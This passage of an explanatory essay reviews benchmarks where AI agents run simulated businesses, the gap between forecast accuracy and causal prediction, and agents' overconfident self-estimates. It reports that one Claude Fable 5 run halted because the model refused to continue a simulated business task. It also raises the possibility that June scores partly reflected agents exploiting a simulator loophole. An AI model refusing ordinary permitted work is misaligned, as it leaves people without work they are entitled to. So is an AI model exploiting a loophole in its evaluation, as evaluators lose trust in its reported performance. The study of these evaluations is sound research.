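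Chen and colleagues also looked for skills that separate the stronger models from the weaker ones. Three of their measures relate to whether agents infer hidden facts and plan with them. The stronger models did better on all three, but the revised paper compares only two strong models with three weak ones. Even if a measure were unrelated to success, the two strong models would take the top two places on it by chance one time in ten.

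The first measure is the share of advertising spending on each customer group that goes to the channel that works best for that group. The simulator has five channels, and each works better for some groups than for others. The agent isn't told these differences but can estimate them from the records of where customers came from. An agent that chose channels at random would score 20 per cent, and in the June version most models scored less than that. An agent that spent a tenth of its budget evenly across the channels to compare them, and the rest on the best one, would score 92 per cent.

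This is the most useful of the three because it compares an agent's choices with a hidden fact that the researchers know. However, an agent can choose well without learning anything. For example, a model might correctly buy LinkedIn advertisements for professionals just because companies usually do. Most models scored low, which suggests that ordinary intuition was a poor guide to this simulator and makes such lucky choices less likely. The evidence of learning would be more convincing if an agent's share of spending on the best channel rose as its records accumulated. An even stronger test would be to swap two channels' rates between runs and see whether the agent's spending shifted to match.

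The second measure is the error in the agent's four-week cash forecasts, averaged over the first four weeks. In June, Opus 4.8 had the lowest error, and stronger models generally forecast better. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the stronger models better understood the effects of their actions.

Early cash forecasts are a weak test of whether an agent understands its customers. A new company has few subscribers and almost no renewals, so most of the change in its cash comes from spending that the agent controls. An agent that plans to spend $10,000 a day and expects no income can forecast that $1 million will fall to $720,000 in four weeks, and it will be right as long as it keeps to its plan. Forecasting is also easier for a cautious agent than for an ambitious one. A forecast that cash will not change would be almost perfect for an agent that did nothing. In Fable 5's best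 revised run, the balance fell to about $626,000 by day 30, so the same forecast made on day 0 would have been about 60 per cent too high.

Chen and colleagues used the early weeks because most of the models' companies were still in business then. A later period would be a much harder test of forecasting, since income would depend on renewals and competitors, but it would exclude models whose companies had gone bankrupt. Comparing each forecast with a simple one, such as the current balance minus planned spending, would at least remove the advantage of having a predictable budget.

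The third measure, intended to capture planning, counts how often the word "if" appears in the agent's notes. Strong models do write useful contingency plans, such as what to do if cancellations rise. But the count is also higher for models that tend to use conditional sentences, and a written plan doesn't show that the agent carried it out. An examiner could instead find the notes whose condition later came true and check what the agent did next.

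The June version also measured how soon the word "competitor" appeared in an agent's files after the competitor's first improvement. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were faster than the rest. The word shows that the agent noticed something, possibly by reading an announcement on the social-media feed, but not that it understood its customers now expected more for the same price.

### The June results and the revised results

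The revised paper changed both the ranking and the main conclusion. The table shows each model's best final balance, in millions of dollars.

| | June 2026 | Revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.2 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 11.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.8 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.3 | not above 1.0 |
| Rule-based baseline | 15.8 | 15.8 |

Three models beat the rule-based baseline in the June version of the paper, but none does in the revised version. In the revised results, only three models finish with more than their starting $1 million.

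Refusals affected Fable 5's June figure of $47.2 million. Chen and colleagues noted at the time that one of its three runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and that some requests in the other two went to Opus 4.8 instead. The results table in 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), a Chinese news report, accordingly counts only two runs. The June figure therefore came from a mixture of two models. But refusals by Fable 5 can't explain why Opus 4.8's own best result fell by 91 per cent.

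Chance probably isn't the whole explanation either. Results vary a great deal between runs, and GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its three June runs, but it would be a considerable coincidence for both leading models to be that unlucky in the revised tests.

If the researchers reran the baseline for the revision, its unchanged score means that the parts of the simulator it uses must have stayed much the same. The baseline doesn't negotiate, offer discounts, commission market research or use social media, and it needs none of the software that connects a language model to the company. A change to any of these could have lowered the models' scores without changing the baseline's. Such a change would fit the figures best, but this is a guess.

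If the revision closed a loophole, the June scores partly measured how well agents exploited it, and the revised scores are better evidence of how well agents run a company. If the revision only changed how agents connect to the simulator, the agents might understand customers as well as they did before. In either case, the June scripts still show what the agents wrote, but the June balances shouldn't be used to argue that the agents modeled the market well.

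Even within the June results, final cash was a poor measure of how well an agent understood its customers. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 finished with similar amounts, but GPT-5.5 kept its customers throughout, while Opus 4.8 gained more customers at first, then cut its spending and had none left by the middle of the run. Claude Opus 4.7 survived to day 500 in every run and finished its best run with about $390,000. It avoided bankruptcy, which most of the other models couldn't do, simply by repeatedly cutting costs.

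### The rule's advantages

The baseline wins in the revised paper. Theory explains why a simple rule can beat a good model on noisy data, but this baseline also had help that the models didn't get.

It sells three plans at $12, $25 and $55 and never changes the prices. It serves a single customer group, spends $6,000 a day developing the product for that group and $750 a day advertising to it, and adds or removes computing capacity according to recent use. If cash falls to $100,000, it stops this spending until the balance recovers. By comparison, Opus 4.8's script on day 77 was based on assumed advertising spending of $85,000 a day in the first week.

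Chen and colleagues chose these settings by trying 24 combinations of prices, target groups, spending levels and cash limits for the full 500 days and reporting the best one. They ran this search with random seed 42, which fixes the simulator's random draws, and tested the language models with the same seed. So they fitted the rule to the same market in which it competed, while the models had no practice in it.

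The rule also advertises on the channel that works best for its chosen group, which it looks up in the simulator's hidden table. Agents have to estimate the best channel from their records, and most of the June models did worse at this than random guessing. The baseline therefore involves no inference, but it benefits from information that agents don't have. It shows that a fixed policy with well-chosen settings can make $15.8 million in this market, but an agent that ignored its data and followed a rule of thumb might not make as much, because it would first have to find the right rule.

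A fairer test would choose the settings on several other seeds, divide the advertising evenly among the channels, and then run the rule once on a new seed. The rule might still win, but its lead over Fable 5 is only about $3 million, and either of those changes could remove it.

Chen and colleagues' reporting also helped the models, because the main figure for each is the best of three runs. This favours risky strategies. Suppose one agent makes $20 million a third of the time and otherwise goes bankrupt, while another makes $10 million every time. The first agent earns only $6.7 million on average, but it has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three runs and so ranking first. GPT-5.5's June results look much like this. If its two bankrupt runs count as zero, it averaged about $7.1 million, less than half the baseline's result.

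All three runs used the same seed, so they show how much a model's own choices vary but not how well it would do in a different market. An agent that happened to favour the right customer group would score well in all three. Testing more seeds would be affordable, since ten more runs would cost about $4,000 at the $386 that 金融界's table lists for Fable 5's best June run.

In both versions of the paper, agents took fewer steps and earned less when they ran in Claude Code or Codex, a similar tool from OpenAI, than in the simple set-up that Chen and colleagues built. The June simulation was still difficult when the researchers shortened it to 50 days, and only GPT-5.5 made a profit.

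Both the baseline rule and the models earn very little compared with what might be possible. Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that an ideal company could finish with $2.2 billion, and the baseline rule reaches less than 1 per cent of that. They assume that the company knows what each group will pay and keeps all its customers, then subtract about half for delays and other friction. Most of the estimated revenue comes from business customers, whom the baseline rule never approaches. An agent that understood the market should have plenty of room to beat the rule, and it would probably have to do so by negotiating, where hidden preferences matter most.

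### Newer models in another simulated business

The revised results include no model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, and newer models may do better. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, includes some of them. Over five runs, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, compared with $9,619 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, only slightly more than the much older Opus 4.7, which averaged $10,937.

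A 61 per cent improvement from one OpenAI model to the next would be more than enough to beat the baseline in CEO-Bench, but the gain in Vending-Bench 2 may not carry over, because the two simulations rank models quite differently. According to Chen and colleagues, Fable 5 finished Vending-Bench 2 with about $5,700, roughly half of Opus 4.7's total, but was far ahead of Opus 4.7 in CEO-Bench. They attribute the contrast to the timing of rewards. A vending business grows steadily once the agent has found workable suppliers and products, while NovaMind has to spend heavily for weeks before its customers repay the investment. An agent can do well in Vending-Bench 2 by repeating what worked last week, but this is much riskier in CEO-Bench because last week's figures may not yet include the effects of last week's decisions.

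### Hidden skills and bad clients

A simulated company can hide facts about its employees as well as its customers. In Collinear AI's *YC-Bench*, the agent starts with $200,000 and runs a simulated AI start-up for a year. It chooses jobs from clients, assigns employees to those jobs and pays its staff every month. According to its documentation, YC-Bench tests skills that include working out how productive employees are and judging whether a job will be finished on time. The agent also has to recognise clients who are trying to take advantage of it.

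Inferring an employee's skill is hard for the same reason as inferring why a customer cancelled. Suppose two employees together finish 12 units of work a week. They might do six each, or one might do ten and the other two, and watching the same pair for more weeks won't show which. Giving one of them a job alone would show how much each contributes. Because YC-Bench is deterministic, a single clean comparison could be conclusive.

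Avoiding bad clients is a weaker test of whether an agent models its clients. An agent could avoid many of them by following a rule such as "never work again for a client whose job lost money", without inferring what the client is trying to do. The rule doesn't protect against a client who behaves well on small jobs to win a large one, and it wrongly drops an honest client whose job ran late because the agent chose the wrong employee. An examiner could use both cases to test whether an agent models the client or only reacts to past losses.

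## Whether good forecasts show that a model is right about new actions

Chen and colleagues took accurate cash forecasts as a sign that an agent understood the effects of its actions, but a program can forecast very well and still be badly wrong about those effects. A forecast predicts what will happen if things go on as they have been. An agent choosing a price needs to know the effect of an *intervention*, an action that changes the process producing the data.

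### A shop that cuts prices when business is good

Suppose a shop buys garden chairs for $14 each and normally sells them for $20. In quiet weeks it sells 100. When the owner sees demand picking up, the shop cuts the price to $18 and sells 180. A program that learns from these records will predict 100 sales at $20 and 180 at $18. As long as the owner keeps to this habit, the forecasts will be right every week.

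But the busy weeks might have brought 150 sales even at $20. The discount would then add only 30 sales, or 20 per cent, while the program attributes all 80 extra sales to it. If the owner asks about discounting in a quiet week, the program predicts that profit will rise from $600 to $720. With a 20 per cent increase, the shop would actually sell 120 chairs at a profit of $4 each, and profit would fall to $480. The program would also recommend keeping the existing discounts, even though they reduce profit by $180 in every busy week.

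Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, write the two quantities as E[q | p, x] and E[q | do(p), x]. The first is average sales q in weeks when the price happened to be p and the other recorded conditions were x. The second is average sales if the shop set the price to p regardless of demand. They also work out the error for a simple case. Let β be the true effect of price on sales, with both measured in logarithms, let ξ be demand that the records leave out, and let δ be how strongly the shop cuts its price when ξ rises. A program fitted to the records learns

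β − δ · Var(ξ) / Var(log p)

For the chair shop, β is −1.73, meaning a 1 per cent price rise lowers sales by about 1.7 per cent. The second term comes to 3.85, so the program estimates β as −5.58. More weeks of the same records would make this estimate more precise but no closer to −1.73.

Hong and colleagues tested whether programs that forecast sales well also predict the effects of price changes well. None of the programs were language models. In simulated sales of facial tissues in 731 stores, more data generally improved the forecasts, but it generally improved the predicted effects of price only when discounts didn't depend on unrecorded demand. On real sales data for snack crackers, in about one case in six, the program with the most accurate forecasts failed to predict that a 10 per cent price rise would lower sales.

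Madapathi (2026) points out in *Outcome-Aware Agents* that the two quantities are equal if the program takes the full state into account and nothing unobserved affects both the action and the outcome. An agent that sets its own prices can come closer to meeting these conditions than one that uses someone else's records, because it can write down everything that influenced each decision. It can also set some prices at random, so that hidden demand can't influence them.

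### The Lucas critique

The Lucas critique is the best-known warning against trusting a model's policy advice just because its forecasts are good. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), by the economist Robert Lucas, examined the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. These models forecast well over short periods, and their simulations implied that a country could keep unemployment lower by accepting higher inflation. Lucas argued that the models' accurate short-term forecasts were no evidence that such simulations were accurate.

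The equations in economic forecasting models summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect. When the government changes its policy, people's expectations change, and the old equations stop describing what they do. One of Lucas's examples is consumer spending, which depends on the income people expect over the long run. A model fitted to years of temporary pay rises would therefore underestimate how much people spend after a permanent one. Forecasters adjusted their equations whenever recent predictions had been off, to cope with shifts in behaviour. These adjustments kept short-term forecasts accurate but didn't show what people would do under a new policy.

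Lucas's problem differs somewhat from the chair shop's because the policy changes how customers behave. In the chair shop example, customers respond to discounts in the same way throughout, and the program's error comes from how it interprets the records. But if the shop began to discount every month, customers would learn to wait for the discount. Offering a discount in a few randomly chosen weeks would correct the program's original error, but the results would still be a poor guide to the effects of regular discounts.

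### Price plans that no merchant had tried

Iyer (2026) measured how far forecast accuracy can be trusted in *Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen*. Iyer trained sales models on merchants' usual price plans, then tested them on plans that no merchant had used. The 18 stores, which sold 20 products for 260 weeks, were simulated, so Iyer could calculate the true effect of any plan.

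The main comparison used two kinds of simulated world. In the "log-linear" world, a temporary price cut of fraction c multiplies sales by

(1 − c)^(−2.5)

and in the "bent" world it multiplies them by

1 + 1.015 · (1 − e^(−c/0.15))

A 20 per cent price cut multiplies sales by 1.75 in both worlds. A 60 per cent cut multiplies them by 9.9 in the log-linear world but only 2.0 in the bent world, where the gain levels off. The merchants' own cuts ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. A setting called planning strength controlled how closely the cuts followed demand, from 0 (random cuts) to 1.5.

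Iyer compared 25 model versions: 12 of a neural-network world model, 12 of LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and one log-linear regression. Each forecast the last eight weeks under the merchants' plan and under eight held-out plans. Two of these deepened every cut, to 50 or 60 per cent. Four moved the regular price up or down by 5 or 10 per cent. One moved promotions to the quietest weeks, and one had no promotions at all. The error on a held-out plan is

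|log(predicted change in sales / true change in sales)|

which is 0 for a correct prediction and 0.69 for one that is double or half the truth. A prediction in the wrong direction counts as a twentyfold miss.

The table shows the rank correlation between forecast error and error on the held-out plans. A positive number means that better forecasters also tended to predict the held-out plans better.

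| Planning strength | All 25 versions, log-linear world | All 25 versions, bent world | Neural network only, log-linear world | Neural network only, bent world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.18 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 | −0.31 | −0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.66 | −0.35 | −0.05 |

Forecast accuracy is therefore a fair guide for choosing between a neural network and LightGBM, but among versions of the network, the one that forecasts best can be the worst at predicting the effects of new actions. Iyer's explanation is that the versions that forecast best had learned the most from the merchants' plans, and that they learned the wrong effect where those plans followed demand, as in the chair shop.

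The reversal is less consistent than the headline figures of −0.69 and −0.35 suggest. It nearly disappears in the bent world at the highest planning strength. The evidence for the reversal comes from 12 versions of one network, and Iyer added the comparison within each kind of model after seeing the first results. The correlation stayed positive throughout among the LightGBM versions, but the network's reversal appeared again (−0.40) in a simulated clinic where doctors gave larger doses to sicker patients. Better forecasters aren't usually worse at predicting new actions, but they aren't reliably better either.

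The models also did not distinguish lasting price changes from temporary ones. In the log-linear world, a temporary 10 per cent price cut raises sales by 30 per cent, but the same cut, if lasting, raises them by only 5 per cent. Using the temporary effect to predict the result of a lasting cut is enough to overstate the gain more than fivefold, and the network overstated it by a factor of 6.4.

Giving the network each product's regular price improved its forecasts, but in the log-linear world it raised the average error on new plans from 1.06 to 1.65. The network now predicted that changing the regular price would hardly affect sales. It still picked the most profitable regular price every time, because a model that predicts that price hardly affects sales will recommend the highest price on offer, which was the right choice in this world. Checking only the decision would therefore have wrongly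 suggested that the network had learned how customers respond to price.

Extra training meant to teach the network the effects of actions made almost no difference. Giving it the regular price and three rules did help: sales never fall as a price cut deepens, the gain from deeper cuts may level off, and a lasting price change has a separate effect. In the bent world, this reduced the network's error from 1.39 (a typical miss by a factor of four) to 0.27 (a factor of 1.3). The simple regression did even better with the same rules, at 0.17. Iyer later added a third world with a response curve that neither set of rules could reproduce, where the network beat the regression in 36 of 40 simulations.

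So most of the improvement came from Iyer's assumptions about shoppers. A language model may have learned similar assumptions from its training text. It could then answer sensibly about an untried price without having inferred anything from the company's own records. To check whether it had, an examiner would have to test it with different customers.

Iyer also checked the rules against real supermarket data, which contain only plans that merchants tried. The rules lowered the network's error on unusually deep price cuts, from 0.63 to 0.56 in one data set, but didn't help with lasting price changes.

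### Predicting changes to a contact centre

*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) tests how well language models predict the effects of changes to a company. Each model reads 26 weeks of management reports from the telephone contact centre of a fictional bank. It first chooses a plan from eight types of change: staffing, opening hours, call routing, callbacks, an AI voice agent, AI assistance for staff, online self-service and coaching. Then, in a fresh conversation, it forecasts the effects of a list of such changes that is the same for every model. The outcomes include how many callers hang up, how long they wait and what the staff cost.

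The benchmark finds the true effect of each change by running the simulator on the same calls with and without it. It does this for 200 random sequences of calls and averages the differences. The chair shop's mistake can't distort these answers, because demand is identical in both runs. Siddiqui and Perera built the simulator from a bank's call records from 1999 and checked it against later months and against a second bank. Those records contain no data on AI voice agents, so the simulated effects of changes involving them are based on published figures and assumptions.

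They tested ten models on 14 banks, among them GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and ranked the nine that completed enough runs. A model gives a best estimate of each effect and a range that should contain the true value 80 per cent of the time. The score, where lower is better, is

width of the range + 10 × distance by which the true effect falls outside it

The baseline is a forecast of exactly zero effect, with a range of zero width. The nine models improved on it by 53 to 77 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra did best.

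This comparator is easy to beat. If the true effect is 1, a forecast of exactly zero scores 10. A forecast of "somewhere between −1.5 and 1.5" scores 3, a 70 per cent improvement, even though it doesn't predict the direction of the effect. Part of the models' advantage could therefore come from expressing uncertainty.

The models' forecasts reflected more than that, because on average every model got the direction of every effect right, including some that were not obvious. For instance, coaching made more callers hang up because it took staff off the phones. Assuming that every improvement helps every outcome would have led to the wrong prediction here.

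The models were much worse at predicting the size of effects. They predicted that a voice agent would raise repeat contacts by 0.46 to 0.58 percentage points, but the rise in the simulator was 0.10. They predicted that callbacks would shorten the average wait by 1.1 to 5.4 seconds, but the simulator's figure was 0.2. The banks' documents included optimistic claims from vendors, which might explain the overestimate for callbacks but not the one for repeat contacts, since those are a drawback of the product. The simulator's figure for voice agents is partly an assumption, so the models' predictions could be closer to the truth for real banks than for these simulated ones.

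Good forecasts didn't always lead to good plans. GPT-6 Luna's forecasts were almost as good as Claude Haiku 5.5's, with improvements of 59 per cent for Luna and 62 per cent for Haiku. But Haiku's plans saved between 5 and 7 per cent of the cost of making no change, while Luna's saved only 0.7 per cent. Siddiqui and Perera also compared the models' plans with those found by an automatic search that could try 540 plans in the simulator. GPT-6 Astra found a better plan than the search in half of its runs.

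The researchers also had 12 models forecast the effects of 33 real changes at disguised organisations. They used a fairer comparator this time, a forecast of zero effect with a range based on how much the outcome normally varied. The models' ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on the simulated banks. But except in the randomised trials, the "observed effect" was the difference between the periods before and after the change. If a contact centre hires staff just as a wave of complaints dies down, that difference includes the effects of both. The agreement between the rankings therefore shows that the better forecasters in the simulator were also better at predicting what followed real changes, but it is weaker evidence that they knew what those changes caused.

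### Checking that bad strategies lose

A business simulation can't reveal much about understanding if careless strategies do well in it. Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Business Arena*, where an agent runs an international trading shop for 30 simulated days, starting with $80,000. For each type of decision, they compared scripted strategies that used the available evidence with scripted strategies that ignored or misused it. The table gives the average final worth for three types of decision.

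| Decision | Uses the evidence | Misuses it | Ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to stock | $144,069 | $80,433 (buys only the cheapest products) | $65,816 (buys in bulk blindly) |
| How to price | $144,069 | $93,806 (fixed high markup) | $35,697 (sells near cost) |
| How to react to news | $115,791 (acts only on confirmed events) | $109,183 (follows every rumour) | $91,883 |

In a separate test of how to handle unexpected incidents, a script that acted on misleading signals did worse in all ten simulated markets than one that ignored incidents. It finished with an average of $74,264, compared with $103,106 for the other script.

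The pricing result is reassuring, because a fixed high markup earns $50,000 less here than prices that respond to costs and sales, whereas in PrefBench a fixed high opening price beat every language model. But final worth would barely distinguish a careful agent from a gullible one, because following every rumour earns only about $6,600 less than checking first, and $17,300 more than ignoring the news. An examiner would have to look at what each agent spent its money on. The gullible script put 35 per cent of its event-related spending into a false rumour, and the careful script put in nothing.

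These checks cover only the bad strategies that the designers thought of. The winning scripts are also fixed programs, some of them simple, so a high score shows that an agent used the evidence but not that it represents what customers want. Still, the checks can prevent serious mistakes. Madapathi had to withdraw an earlier claim that a supposedly causal model, which had learned no causal links, made a planner 36 times safer. The task turned out to test only whether a model could handle unusually large action values.

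### A test for an agent that runs a business

An examiner could combine these ideas in a simulated company such as CEO-Bench, where the customers' true preferences are recorded. Each of the four steps proposed below is aimed at a different heuristic.

One test is to compare an agent's forecasts with simple ones, such as assuming that next month's cash or customer count will equal this month's, or extending a straight line through the recent figures. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' cash forecasts only with one another. An agent that can't beat both simple forecasts may just be assuming that the future will resemble the past. An agent that beats both is doing more than that, but it could simply know which customers pay on which day, or have learned the merchant's habits, like the program in the chair shop.

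**Ask about prices nobody has tried.** Return to the subscription business, with customers who value the plan at $45 and follow the noisy-choice rule with β at 0.2 per dollar. The company has only ever charged between $28 and $32. One agent has worked out the customers' valuation and the rule. A second has drawn a straight line through the renewal rates at $28 and $32. For every 1,000 customers, they predict these renewals:

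| Price | Agent with the correct model | Agent with the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 953 | 949 |
| $40 | 731 | 857 |
| $50 | 269 | 765 |

At $30, the predictions differ by about three renewals, but the actual number typically varies by about seven through chance alone, so an ordinary forecast would rarely distinguish the agents. At $50, the predictions differ by almost 500 renewals. The second agent expects that raising the price from $30 to $50 would increase revenue from about $28,500 to $38,300, but revenue would actually fall to about $13,400.

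To get the true answers, the examiner can copy the company, change the price in the copy and count the renewals. Business Arena already has a tool that saves the whole state of a run and continues it in different ways. CEO-Bench gives each part of the simulator its own stream of random numbers, which would help keep the original and the copy comparable. The examiner should choose the prices and the weeks, because the agent's own choices may depend on demand.

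This step rules out straight-line extrapolation and the chair shop's error, but it also needs a comparison with a prediction of no effect. In Hong and colleagues' simulated stores, three programs received extra variables that influenced prices but not demand. Their forecasts improved, but their predictions of price effects became less accurate than assuming no effect.

An agent can reason well and still be wrong at $50, because noisy records from $28 to $32 fit many different curves. The examiner should therefore ask for a range as well as a best estimate. The examiner should also let the agent pay for a small experiment, as RehearsalBench does with a two-week pilot that costs $15,000. An agent that gives a wide range and asks for a trial at $36 understands the limits of its data better than one that confidently gives a single number.

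An examiner can test an agent by swapping customers' preferences midway through a run. Suppose students have small budgets and consultants have large budgets and high standards. The examiner exchanges the two groups' budgets and standards but leaves their names, past records and advertising channels unchanged. An agent that relies on the stereotype that students want the cheapest plan will keep offering it to them. A rule tuned to the original market, like the baseline in CEO-Bench, will keep spending money on the group it was tuned for.

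AutumnBench changes its rules in a similar way, but in small grid worlds where mistakes do little harm. In a company, an agent that just repeats whatever sold best last month will also adapt eventually. The examiner should therefore record how many purchases and cancellations the agent sees before it changes its strategy, and ask it again about prices it hasn't tried soon after the swap. Preferences in CEO-Bench drift even without intervention, so a second copy of the company without the swap would show how much the agent changes its prices anyway.

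If an agent has written a simulator to predict its customers' behaviour, the examiner can run two copies of the company and remove the simulator from one. If the agent's decisions are worse without the simulator, it was helping. If they stay the same, the agent may have been setting prices by a rule of thumb and running the simulator without using its predictions.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. They let nine models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, try out actions in an exact copy of a game or simulated room before acting. Optional access to the copy lowered the average success rate of six models and raised it slightly for two, compared with no access. Forcing the models to use the copy lowered results further. These models are well behind the current generation, and they were given the simulator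 instead of writing it. But the simulator was perfect and still didn't help most of them, so when an agent does equally well without its simulator, the simulator isn't necessarily bad.

After the examiner removes the simulator, the agent might also write it again or still have its conclusions in a memory file. A more precise test leaves the simulator in place and alters its output, much as Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced Gemma's beliefs about a user. If the altered simulator predicts that customers will tolerate a price of $40, an agent that uses it should become more likely to charge $40. The examiner should alter only the predictions for untried prices, because a sensible agent would ignore output that contradicted the company's own records.

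## Agents forecasting their own results

An agent that is thinking of raising its price to $40 has to predict what its customers will do, and also what it will do itself. If cancellations jump in the second week, it might hold the price, reverse the increase or hand out discounts, and its cash at the end of the quarter depends on which. Written out, its chance of success is

P(success) = Σₐ P(I take action a) × P(success if I take action a)

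Suppose an advertising campaign breaks even 60 per cent of the time if the agent keeps it going after a poor first week, and 10 per cent of the time if the agent stops it early. If the agent knows both figures and assumes it will keep going, it forecasts 60 per cent. But if it actually stops early half the time, the right forecast is 35 per cent. The agent's forecast is 25 points too high because it misjudges how often it will stop early, even though it has both figures right.

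Unlike a weather forecaster, an agent can also make its own forecast come true. If it predicts that a campaign will fail and never starts it, no result will contradict the prediction. For the same reason, an agent in CEO-Bench whose company did nothing could forecast the company's cash almost perfectly.

### Predicting success

Most studies of self-prediction use programming tasks, because automatic tests show whether the agent succeeded. An agent is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it succeeds, so that it completes about 70 per cent of the tasks it gives a 70 per cent chance. An agent that completes 35 per cent of its tasks and gives every task a 35 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help anyone decide which tasks to give it. That requires *discrimination*, which researchers measure as the probability that a task the agent completes got a higher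 estimate than one it failed, where guessing would score 0.5.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

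The researchers then tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row and told it the result of every contract it accepted. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model could do about half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all. A model that accepted only the tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

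All the models kept predicting success more than half the time, even after failing half their attempts. Some still made more money as they went along. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts and its profits had risen, while GPT-4.1 barely changed and earned roughly nothing. But Sonnet 3.5 got no better at distinguishing the contracts it would complete from those it would fail.

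A model can earn more without learning anything about which tasks it can do. Suppose it gains a dollar for each accepted task it completes and loses a dollar for each one it fails. It gives a 90 per cent chance to tasks it completes 65 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent to an equal number that it completes 35 per cent of the time. It accepts them all and, on average, earns nothing. If it lowers every estimate by 25 points, it declines the harder tasks and earns an average of 15 cents per contract offered. A heuristic such as "be more careful after a loss" could produce this improvement.

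Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, allowing for some dislike of risk, but those probabilities were wrong. In Okcu and colleagues' maze, by contrast, the model's moves were worse than its own beliefs warranted. Barkan and colleagues had switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating its chances. The models may therefore have had less opportunity to think about their limits than they would in ordinary use.

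### Doubt that doesn't help

Barkan and colleagues gave ten models a set of real software repairs and asked them to re-estimate their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models all became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became much less overconfident.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second agent, built on the same model, examine the work in progress and later the finished solution, and estimate the chance of success. The table shows the average estimate, in per cent, for 100 harder programming tasks.

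| Model | A quarter of the way | Three-quarters of the way | Finished solution | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 67 | 47 | 73 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 67 | 77 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58 | 17 | 61 | 27 |

The agents' estimates of their own success fell while they worked and were high again for the finished solution. The drop was mostly uninformative, because estimates fell about as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed. Opus 4.5's mid-run estimate of 17 per cent was below its true success rate of 27 per cent, so it was not overconfident, but its discrimination between successful and failed runs was 0.52, barely better than chance. Only Gemini's estimates distinguished successes from failures noticeably better later in the run than at the start.

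For all three models, estimates made before any work began separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made after reading the finished solution, though the differences are small enough to be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that, if the differences are real, a plausible-looking solution draws attention away from how hard the task was. In one case, the agent first estimated a 45 per cent chance of success because it doubted that it could find the exact name of a browser setting. It gave 82 per cent after seeing a tidy solution, but the solution failed.

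Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs made its estimates better calibrated, but this result calls for the same suspicion as Sonnet 3.5's profits. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction lowered estimates by 11 points on good solutions and 12 on bad ones, so it made the agent more pessimistic without making it better at telling them apart. A simple statistical correction to the original estimates worked better. With the other two models, estimates fell further on bad solutions than on good ones, as we would expect if the agents were examining the solutions more carefully, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

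All these models are at least a generation old, but newer models are overconfident too. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, overestimating its success rate by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 and 41 points. Every model lowered its predictions for the harder benchmark, but by less than its success rate fell.

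### What training on outcomes teaches

A handful of failures in the prompt is not much experience. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the outcomes of many attempts at tasks in text-based environments. At each step, the model stated its confidence c that the whole attempt would succeed, and training rewarded it mainly through the formula

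1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. On average, this reward is highest when c equals the true probability of success, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating in either direction. In one environment, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

So the errors can shrink a great deal with experience. Hathidara examined what the model had learned by comparing several attempts at the same task. The trained model could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it had much more trouble distinguishing an attempt that would succeed from one that would fail at the same task. In terms of the formula at the start, it had learned its overall odds on each kind of task but was poor at predicting how its own choices would turn out in a particular attempt.

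Hathidara also compared the model's confidence with a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output. In recorded runs from three environments, the formula scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 for discrimination, while the trained model's confidence scored 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. In two of the three, a rule close to predicting failure when a run had gone on too long therefore beat the model's confidence. With the influence of step number and length removed, the model's confidence still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, compared with roughly 0.5 before training. The model had learned something beyond the rule, but less than its raw scores alone would suggest.

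### Predicting cost and time

If agents' overconfidence came from a general optimism, they would also underestimate how much their work costs and how long it takes. They do underestimate cost. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents inspected a task and predicted how many tokens they would use on it. All the models guessed too low, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was never above 0.39. Part of this error was unavoidable because token use varies between runs of the same task. The most expensive of four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many.

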